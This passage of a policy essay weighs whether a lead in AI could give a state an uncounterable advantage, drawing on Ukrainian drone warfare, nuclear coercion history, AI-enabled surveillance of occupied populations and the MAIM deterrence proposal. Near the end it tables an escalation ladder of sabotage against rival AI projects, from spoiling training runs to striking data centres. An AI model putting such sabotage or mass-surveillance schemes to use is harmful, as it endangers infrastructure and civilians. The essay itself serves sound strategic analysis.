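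Ukraine built this industry very quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. By July 2026 President Zelensky was claiming output of ten million drones of all kinds a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ukraine did this without a lead in AI, driven by urgent need and helped by foreign money and imported parts.

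So far these drones have made attacking harder. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes a "kill zone" 15 to 25 kilometres deep, where drones threaten anything that moves. Neither army can gather large forces near the front, so Russian infantry often advance in groups of one to three. Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk. According to Re: Russia, Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in a year of offensives, and more than 400,000 of its soldiers were killed or wounded.

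Pilots still fly most of these drones, but a lead in AI could change that. In 2025 Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, became very good at cutting Ukrainian supply routes. Ukraine then hunted down its operators, and Rubikon also struggled to train enough new ones as it expanded, so by early 2026 it was much less effective. Autonomous drones would have no pilots to kill or train, and jamming their radio link would not stop them. Ukraine has already used a limited form of autonomy. In June 2025 its security service attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones smuggled in on trucks, and said some had switched to AI guidance when they lost their signal.

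Better guidance would also reduce the number of drones wasted. Euromaidan Press reports that in one month this summer Russia launched 301,000 FPV drones and Ukraine launched about 50% more. It reports about 39,300 Russian casualties that month, up to 90% of them caused by FPV drones. That is roughly 13 Ukrainian drones per casualty, though many were aimed at vehicles and buildings. If AI cut that to four, the same stock of drones would do about three times the damage.

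Defenders adapt as well, and in Ukraine in 2026 each side took only a few months to find at least a partial answer to the other's latest weapon. That spring, Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale against the long-range drones Russia sends at its cities. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and that Russian attacks then declined. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine shot down fell. By late September Ukraine was destroying 55% of the jet drones, and Zelensky said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

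Defence can also be cheaper than attack. One Ukrainian interceptor costs less than $2,000 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*), while most estimates of the price of the propeller-driven Russian drones it targets start at about $20,000. Even if Ukraine needs three interceptors for each drone, they cost about 30% as much as the drone, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.3. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* suggests that counter-drone technology is improving so fast that drones may never again dominate as they did early in this war. But a low ratio only helps a country that has enough interceptors in the right places when the attack begins.

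### Better and faster decisions

Armies already use software to decide what to attack. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, sensor data and weapons into one live picture of the battlefield, and the defence ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025. The American military's Maven Smart System uses AI to pick out possible targets in images and other data, and had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. With its help, about 20 people in one American corps reportedly did as much targeting work as some 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison doesn't measure whether the targets were worth hitting.

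The Institute for the Study of War gives the Delta software and a new corps structure some of the credit for Ukraine's better planning in 2026. In March Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind earlier Russian positions, and in April Russia lost more ground than it gained. The institute also credits longer-range strikes on supply routes and SpaceX's decision to block Russian users from its Starlink satellite internet service, so it is hard to say how much Delta contributed. Neither army has yet made a large breakthrough.

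Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfectly intelligent military planner would often lose, because capable opponents learn to be unpredictable. Weisiger is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose policy centre, Perry World House, published the essay. Suppose an attacker can advance along either of two roads, and the defender has reserves to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever its planner is. A campaign that needs four such breakthroughs in a row succeeds about 6% of the time. Germany beat France in 1940 with a brilliant plan, but it was a gamble, because the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner.

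Terrain and supply limit the planner too. Defenders can spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AI might find the best way through such a defence, but Weisiger expects even that to be "far from free". Defenders will also concentrate their fire on whichever new weapon works best, so the attacker needs constant replacements and can advance only as fast as its factories and trucks supply them.

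Weisiger also expects military AI to have blind spots that opponents could exploit. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program that was normally far stronger than any human, using a weakness that another program had discovered. But that second program could play any number of games against the Go program to find the weakness. An army facing a secret military AI would have to find its weaknesses during the war, while its soldiers were dying.

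The coin toss also stops working if the attacker can see where the reserves are. An attacker whose AI tracked every vehicle from satellites and drones could send its forces down the other road before the reserves had time to move. A lead in AI would therefore probably help a commander more by improving what the army sees and how fast it reacts than by producing cleverer plans. For the same reason, decoys and camouflage would help the defender more than a better general would.

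### Technology and mistakes in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War is the standard example of technology crushing a large army, and Aschenbrenner's argument about superintelligence relies on it. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that technology was only half the explanation. By his count, the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, and he attributes these low losses to the combination of its advanced weapons and serious mistakes by the Iraqi army.

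About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six weeks of bombing before the ground war, and many of their crews fought back. But the elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The sand revealed their positions from thousands of metres away, and American shells went straight through it. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force that American tanks were coming. At the Battle of 73 Easting, American cavalry destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

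Researchers built a detailed computer simulation of that battle and reran it under different conditions. They could correct either Iraqi mistake, or remove the thermal sights that let American crews see through a sandstorm and the air supremacy that kept Iraqi crews out of their vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
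| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

With the same technology, the attackers lost two vehicles when the defenders made these two basic mistakes and more than 70% of their force when they didn't. American skill mattered too. When the simulated attackers arrived in a straggling column, they lost more than 25 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both mistakes. Simulations can't fully reproduce a battle, but training exercises in the Mojave Desert also suggest that skill matters. American units with modern M1A1 tanks usually lost there to a skilled opposing force that played the part of an army with Soviet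 T-72s.

Biddle's argument should reassure only well-trained armies. The better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can survive, and in the simulation a single mistake was enough to cause disaster. An AI that watched the whole front would find badly hidden tanks and sleeping sentries much faster than human analysts could. Even without the world's best model, a defender could use AI to find the same mistakes in its own positions, such as a tank hidden only by a pile of sand.

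### An economy that outgrows the rest

A state might also win by producing far more than anyone else. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone. The essay is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its author calls the argument speculative.

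If AGI and robots let an economy turn its output into more workers, a larger economy would grow faster. In Forethought's simple model, output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose one economy is twice as large as another and initially grows at 10% a year, while the smaller one grows at 5%. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one after five years and six times after eight. At ten years the formula makes the larger economy infinite, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to slow its growth before then.

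This works only for a country or bloc that starts with more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise that share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. It also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

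A harder problem for the leader is that others can copy its technology. AGI would be most profitable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AGI abroad, and much of the new machinery would end up there. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems replaced the human staff who know the secrets.

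How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly an automated economy could double in size. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat longer with construction delays, using American data on what 402 industries buy from each other. If two economies start at the same size and grow equally fast, but one starts growing earlier, its output will be 2^(head start ÷ doubling time) times the other's.

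| Doubling time | Leader's output after a 7-month head start | Leader's output after a 2-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times the follower's | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 5 times | 256 times |

At Binder's rate, a seven-month lead gives the United States one and a half times the industrial output of a rival of equal size. But China's factories already produce at least one and a half times as much as America's, so the lead might only cancel China's advantage. Growth would also be slower in the first years, because countries would have to build the robots and automated factories. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand, and Binder expects its first doubling to take about four years.

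Much faster doubling would change the result. Forethought imagines a company with $1 trillion of machines that double every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. With yearly doubling, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if no one else grew. Forethought originally thought monthly doubling soon after AGI was unlikely, but later added that very rapid progress in AI software would make it more plausible.

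Most economists expect something less dramatic. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that tasks that improve slowly, or "weak links", would hold back the rest of the economy. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This reply is persuasive if workers can easily move to the remaining tasks, but less so if those tasks need rare skills.

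A larger economy also doesn't guarantee victory. Russia's economy is about ten times the size of Ukraine's, but Russia still hasn't won after more than four years, partly because richer countries have paid for many of Ukraine's weapons. But if one state's economy outgrew all the others combined, no other countries could pay for its victim's defence.

### Weapons that nobody has invented

AI might also discover weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Weisiger calls these "wonder-weapons" and points out that, almost by definition, no one can predict what they would look like. This makes the argument very hard to test. Sceptics can show that a particular proposed weapon would fail, but believers can always answer that a superintelligence would think of a better one. Believers also can't prove that such a weapon is possible, at least until somebody builds one.

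The history of the atomic bomb partly supports both sides. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy two cities, which no general in 1937 could have planned for. But the bomb took an enormous industrial effort, and the attempt to keep it secret helped reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

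Any new weapon would need energy, materials, testing and some way of reaching its target. Governments can watch for signs of these even if they don't know what the weapon is. The possibility of such a weapon is a good reason for caution, but it is little help in estimating how likely the weapon is or when it might arrive, so a forecast can't rely on it much.

### How large a lead would break these defences?

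Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between armies that use it well and armies that don't, but he expects much smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks only AGI. He argues that many of the benefits of speed come from AI well below AGI, so a defender with good but not leading AI would have most of them. AI would also make a well-supplied defensive position even more dangerous to approach.

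These arguments weaken as the gap grows, mainly because adaptation takes time. Ukraine needed about three months to start shooting down most of Russia's jet drones. If the leader used AI to redesign its drones' software and tactics every two weeks, and the defender still needed three months to counter each version, the leader would be six versions ahead by the time the defender had countered one. New airframes and engines would take longer, so this advantage would be greatest in guidance, jamming and deception.

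Ukraine also had room to retreat and allies to supply it. A small country might have neither, particularly if the attacker blockaded its ports and disrupted its networks on the first day. If AI guidance made each drone several times as effective, the attacker's prewar stockpile could exhaust the country's interceptors within days. Biddle's simulation suggests that even the most skilled soldiers could lose because of one gap in their preparations.

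Such a country could still retaliate to some extent. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). It has used such weapons against refineries deep inside Russia, but the strikes have not made Russia stop fighting. They would achieve even less against a state leading in AI that had much better air defences and a homeland an ocean away.

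## Would such an advantage make others obey?

A country that cannot stop an attack or hurt the attacker can still refuse a demand. The stronger state then has to carry out its threat, which may not get it what it wanted. In the hypothetical dispute over a naval base, the leading AI power wants a government to sign a lease. It can black out the country, but the government may still refuse to sign.

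In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why compelling a state differs so much from destroying it. He introduced the word "compellence" for using threats to make another state do something, rather than to deter it from acting. A state that wants to deter can set a limit and wait, perhaps forever, but one that wants to compel has to set a deadline, or the target will stall. The target must then give way publicly, and usually has to hand over something it already holds. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) points out that people and nations will generally risk more to keep what they have than to gain something new. The target therefore often cares more about the outcome than the state making the demand.

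The target must also believe the threat. Few governments would believe that a state would destroy their capital over a lease, so the threat has to be in proportion to the demand. A limited threat also leaves the target with something to lose. Finally, the state must assure the target that it will not carry out the threat if the target complies, just as a gunman who threatens to shoot if you take another step implies that he won't shoot if you stand still.

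A very large lead in AI would make a state's threats easier to believe, because it would risk little by carrying them out. But other governments would have less reason to trust its promises to demand nothing more. If the target can't resist, nothing obliges the leader to stop after gaining one naval base, and giving up the base may leave the target weaker when the next demand comes. The target therefore has a reason to refuse the first demand if it expects many more.

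### The American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted just over four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1946 the stockpile included fewer than a dozen of the metal cores a bomb needs, while a war was estimated to require about 400 bombs. President Truman learned the stockpile's true size in 1947, and someone in the room remembered that he "looked grim and gray". Official figures released much later give 13 bombs in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949.

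Hardly anyone knew this. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the US atomic energy law, complained that only a few officials could say whether the United States had five bombs, 50 or 500. The Soviet government may have had a better idea than most of Congress, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had told its spies how much uranium and plutonium American plants were producing.

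In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied what would happen if the air force dropped 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It did not expect a surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe. So even before it had an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could retaliate by overrunning America's allies. That ability helped it counter the American monopoly, as did the time it had to adapt.

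Calls for a preventive attack, one launched because the attacker expects to be weaker later, began in these years. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how airmen reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so it was best to destroy the enemy's bombers first. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, argued in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann was even more impatient, saying "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" in a version quoted in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong forum discussion.

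Truman's government rejected these proposals, partly because the attack would probably not have won the war, and partly because of moral and political objections to killing millions of people in a country that had not attacked. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace. The government disowned his speech, and days later Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Officials had also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, four years later than the Soviets actually got one.

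The United States learned of the Soviet nuclear test because aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe it, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. According to the same article, there is unlikely to be a similar way to detect superintelligence. A state with a monopoly on advanced AI might therefore not know when the monopoly had ended, and might keep making threats that its rival could now counter.

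In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and his scientists copied the American plutonium bomb with the help of stolen designs. Soviet diplomats rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing, and that June the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Little in this record suggests that the Soviet government felt it had to obey the United States.

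Truman later suggested that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use the bomb, but Perkovich notes that Truman never made the threat. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though not the kind modified to carry atomic weapons. The deployment may have helped deter the Soviet Union from interfering with the airlift that supplied the city, and fear of the bomb may have helped deter it from attacking western Europe. But the American nuclear monopoly did not get the Soviet army out of eastern Europe, the change the United States most wanted.

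### What happened to 210 threats

Four years of one rivalry are too little evidence to answer this question, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many cases. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

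| Threats | Success rate |
|---|---|
| From states with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| From states without them | 32% |
| From nuclear states against targets without nuclear weapons | 16% |
| All others | 33% |

Once Sechser and Fuhrmann account for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they find no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states in how often their coercive threats succeed. This suggests that nuclear weapons don't help a state make others comply, but it doesn't show that they make compliance less likely. They explain that a nuclear weapon can't capture a city or free a hostage without destroying the city or killing the hostage, that using one would turn much of the world against the user, and that the stakes are seldom high enough to justify these consequences. In 1968, for example, the United States could not make North Korea return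 a captured ship, the USS Pueblo.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig thinks the data are flawed. Responding to an earlier article based on the same dataset, Kroenig (2013) called it "bizarre" that some of the results made military weakness look like an asset in coercion. In his own study of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, he found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win. He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent backs down first.

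Sechser and Fuhrmann make a good objection, which is that about 85% of the crises in Kroenig's data involved no coercive threat. They add that studies of this kind tend to count the 1991 Gulf War crisis as a success for the United States, although Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

Kroenig's result also depends on what counts as superiority. *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) reports a new analysis of similar crisis data by Abby Fanlo and a colleague. States with slightly more nuclear weapons than their opponent were more likely to win, but those with at least twice as many had no advantage. When one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred it 82% of the time, and states with at least 50 times as many always failed. Few crises have been that lopsided, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

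The likely reason for this pattern matters a great deal for AI. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, argue that a vastly weaker state will usually give in before any crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its survival. The crises that historians can count are then mostly those in which the weaker side had decided to hold out, because no crisis occurs when a state obeys quietly.

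Success rates can also understate a strong state's power because they don't measure how much it demands. Suppose a strong state demands 90% of a disputed province, a weaker state demands 30%, and each succeeds half the time. The strong state gains three times as much land on average, despite having the same success rate.

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, doubt that nuclear weapons have won many concessions without an explicit threat, because a target loses little by waiting to see whether one comes. They also think both sides of the debate over nuclear coercion have counted the wrong cases. Most threats by nuclear-armed states were not nuclear threats, and they find only ten real nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to make another state change its behavior. Three worked, at least in part: the American threats to Japan in August 1945 and over Soviet missiles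 in Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Even these successes had other causes. The Soviet Union had just declared war on Japan, and the United States made a concession in return over Cuba.

Downes and Glaser expect a large advantage to help most when the threat comes as a surprise. A government that knows what its opponent has can avoid a confrontation it would lose, so the confrontations that do occur tend to be between well-matched opponents. Japan could not have known about the atomic bomb when it went to war. By their classification, four of the ten threats were at least partly a surprise, and two of those succeeded, compared with one of the other six. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but a secret AI weapon would fit the surprise model much better than a nuclear arsenal that has been known about for decades.

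*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) examines the records of four nuclear crises and concludes that the leaders involved saw superiority as irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. But those leaders feared retaliation or escalation, and an advantage that others could not counter would remove much of that fear.

AI might also avoid two of the problems Sechser and Fuhrmann identify. A drone attack or a regional blackout can be much smaller than a nuclear explosion, so a threat to cause one is easier to believe. And drones followed by troops can capture a naval base. Even so, the list of failed threats includes American demands on Iraq in 1990, Serbia in 1998 and Afghanistan in 2001. In each case the United States had overwhelming conventional forces and a believable threat. All three governments refused, and American forces attacked.

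### When better weapons did bring subjection

Sometimes a state with a large military advantage wins outright by attacking. In September 1898 the British general Herbert Kitchener led about 26,000 men to Omdurman, the capital of the Islamic Mahdist state, which had ruled most of Sudan since 1885. About two-thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. They had modern rifles, artillery, river gunboats and 44 Maxim machine guns. Some 50,000 Mahdists attacked them across open ground, many with swords and spears. By midday about 11,000 Mahdists and 48 of Kitchener's men were dead.

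The Mahdists could not block such an army, hurt Britain at home or adapt before their capital fell, so Britain's advantage was uncounterable in the full sense. Soon afterwards, in January 1899, an agreement put Sudan under joint British and Egyptian rule, with Britain in charge in practice. Troops under British command killed the Mahdist ruler that November, and Sudan did not become independent until 1956.

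Yet better weapons had failed in the same country 15 years earlier. In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men, led by a British officer and equipped with modern rifles and artillery, after it marched into dry country and ran short of water. Kitchener spent more than two years on his campaign and built a railway across the desert, so his troops arrived well supplied. His opponent then made the mistake of attacking in daylight. After the conquest, usually fewer than 150 British political officers ran a territory of about a million square miles, relying on local sheikhs, Egyptian clerks and Sudanese soldiers.

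The Spanish conquest of Mexico, the comparison Hendrycks and colleagues chose, depended even more on local help. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed several hundred, so steel, horses and cannon were not enough. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

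In between, smallpox had reached the city and killed much of its population, including the new emperor. It badly weakened the defence, but it also killed Tlaxcalans, so it can't by itself explain why one side won. Organisation also mattered. The Spaniards built 13 small warships to control the lake around the city and cut off its food, and Cortés held together an alliance of peoples who had their own quarrels.

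The siege might still have succeeded without smallpox, though probably later and with heavier losses, but it would almost certainly have failed without the allies. Epidemics probably did more to keep Spain in power than to put it there, because those of the following decades killed most of the people who might have rebelled. A state with a lead in AI could not count on an epidemic unless it was willing to cause one, but it could look for allies among the target's neighbours and political factions.

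### Winning the war and losing the country

The United States had more than 540,000 troops in Vietnam at the peak in 1969. Its aircraft dropped over seven million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, about three times as much as in the Second World War. More than 58,000 Americans died, as did probably around a million Vietnamese communist fighters. North Vietnam captured Saigon in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left.

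North Vietnam had Soviet and Chinese weapons, and the United States did not invade it, partly because it feared war with China. The Taliban in Afghanistan had no such patron, though they had a refuge in Pakistan. In 2001, American aircraft and small ground teams, working with Afghan allies, drove the Taliban from power in about two months. The United States then tried for nearly 20 years to keep a friendly government in place, and about 2,400 of its soldiers died. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before American forces had finished withdrawing.

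American forces could destroy almost anything they could find in either country, but they often couldn't tell fighters from civilians. Villagers who knew who the fighters were had good reason to keep quiet, since the insurgents would still be there after the Americans left. The United States could have killed far more people, but it wanted to leave a friendly country behind.

### Could AI make an occupation last?

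Controlling a hostile population has historically taken many people. The American army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents gives 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants as a common minimum. Occupying a country of 20 million would therefore take 400,000, which few states could keep abroad for long. If AI and robots did nine-tenths of the work, 40,000 would be enough. Nobody knows whether they could do that much, but a large power could keep 40,000 people abroad indefinitely.

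Surveillance is the part of enforcing obedience that AI already does well. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, used about 91,000 full-time employees and even more informers to watch 16 million people. An AI system could listen to every telephone call and read every message with a fraction of that staff. China has built something like this in Xinjiang, where a police data system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week in June 2017. According to leaked government documents, officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. But the authorities also recruited tens of thousands of police to run checkpoints and make arrests, even though China had governed the region for decades.

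An occupier would have to identify insurgents very accurately to avoid making new enemies. Suppose 20,000 of a country's 20 million inhabitants are insurgents, and a system identifies 99% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 19,800 insurgents and 199,800 innocent people, so about 91% of the people it flags would be innocent. If the error rate for innocent people fell to 0.01%, it would flag only about 2,000 of them, or 9% of the total. Better AI could therefore let an occupier catch insurgents while creating fewer new ones. But insurgents will leave their phones at home, use other people's accounts and feed the system false leads.

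A state that can identify its opponents still needs someone willing to act against them. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's protesters, but when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot. Armed machines under central control would not depend on troops being willing to shoot, and losing them would cause no grief at home. Drones in Ukraine have so far been good at killing people, but making people obey also involves searching houses, making arrests and running water companies, and no army has machines that can do all of these reliably.

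A population can also refuse to work. When French and Belgian troops occupied Germany's Ruhr region in 1923, miners and railwaymen stopped working for them, and the occupiers had to bring in their own railway staff. The strikes made the occupation much less profitable, but the German government called them off after eight months because paying the strikers was ruining its currency. Such a strike would do little harm to an occupier with automated mines, railways and offices.

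The countries most exposed to this kind of control may be those with the most digital records, rather than those that were easiest to occupy in the past. Afghanistan's mountain villages had few cameras, bank records or reliable lists of inhabitants for an AI to use. The prosperous country in the naval base example probably has digital identity cards, electronic payments and near-universal smartphone use. An occupier that captured those systems intact could start watching people on the first day. Officials could make that harder by destroying the records before they fled. Dutch resistance members tried to destroy Amsterdam's population registry in 1943 by setting fire to it.

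## Would threatened rivals let such a lead arise?

A state has to build an overwhelming lead in AI before it can threaten anyone with it, and its rivals may try to stop it before then. China or Russia could sabotage an American AI project, or bomb its data centres, while their own nuclear weapons still worked. If rivals would reliably do this, no state would gain an uncounterable advantage. But fear of such an advantage could also start a war even when no state was going to gain one.

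### Why a state might attack while it still can

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fail to reach one because of a commitment problem, in which the settlement depends on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power are especially likely to create this problem.

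Suppose two states dispute a province that yields $100 billion a year, and each counts only the next ten years of income. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would cost each $150 billion. Fighting is therefore worth $350 billion to each on average (half of $1,000 billion, minus $150 billion). If one offered the other $40 billion a year, the first would keep $600 billion over the ten years and the second would get $400 billion, so both would do better than by fighting.

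Now suppose the state making the offer will be unbeatable in a year. It would then have no reason to keep paying. The other state can count on at most the first year's $100 billion, which is much less than $350 billion, so it attacks.

A smaller shift in power can make peace possible. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45% and stayed there, a later war over the remaining nine years would still be worth $255 billion to it. Its rival would have to leave it at least that much. Together with the first year's revenue, the declining state would get at least $355 billion, slightly more than it could expect from fighting now.

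An uncounterable advantage is the extreme case of a shift in power, because it leaves the weaker side no chance of winning a war. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise to China that would still bind the United States after it gained such an advantage, when the usual international pressure would no longer work. The leader may be tempted to fight too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

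Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have made them. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. None of those three countries had nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do.

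### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would act to prevent such a lead. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence first endangers its rivals, because it could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Rivals will therefore want to stop the project, and AI projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. Since a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start, they expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

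The attacks would form a ladder, with each step more severe and more visible than the last.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
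| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone would need to use missiles. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. Burying the data centres would protect them from missiles but not from hackers or disloyal staff. It would also make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

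MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because rivals threaten to make the project fail. Mutual assured destruction relies on punishment, and nobody has to carry out the threat unless deterrence fails. Under MAIM, rivals would attack before the leader had harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

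According to the theory, this standoff is already the default and states should preserve it. To keep it stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on the escalation ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want governments to leave their data centres unfortified, much as the superpowers agreed to limit their own missile defences in a 1972 treaty.

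Delaney divides the claim about the default into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give the whole sequence about a 25% chance. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a sequence can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Even someone who was 90% confident of each step should give the whole sequence only a 73% chance.

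Whether MAIM is desirable depends largely on which disaster seems worse. According to Delaney, someone who thinks people cannot learn to control superintelligence without a long pause might accept some attacks on data centres to get one, while someone who mainly fears a nuclear winter would not.

### Would anyone know when to attack, and would it work?

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask when China would decide that American progress had gone too far. The leader could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack.

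Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing a red line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. They add that a vague threat can also deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

This red line may come very late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that better programming skills also make an AI better at AI research. A company could therefore come very close to the line while doing work that nobody objects to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But the 1,300 company employees who signed the July 2026 letter thought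 full automation was already close, and the last step towards it might look like an ordinary software update.

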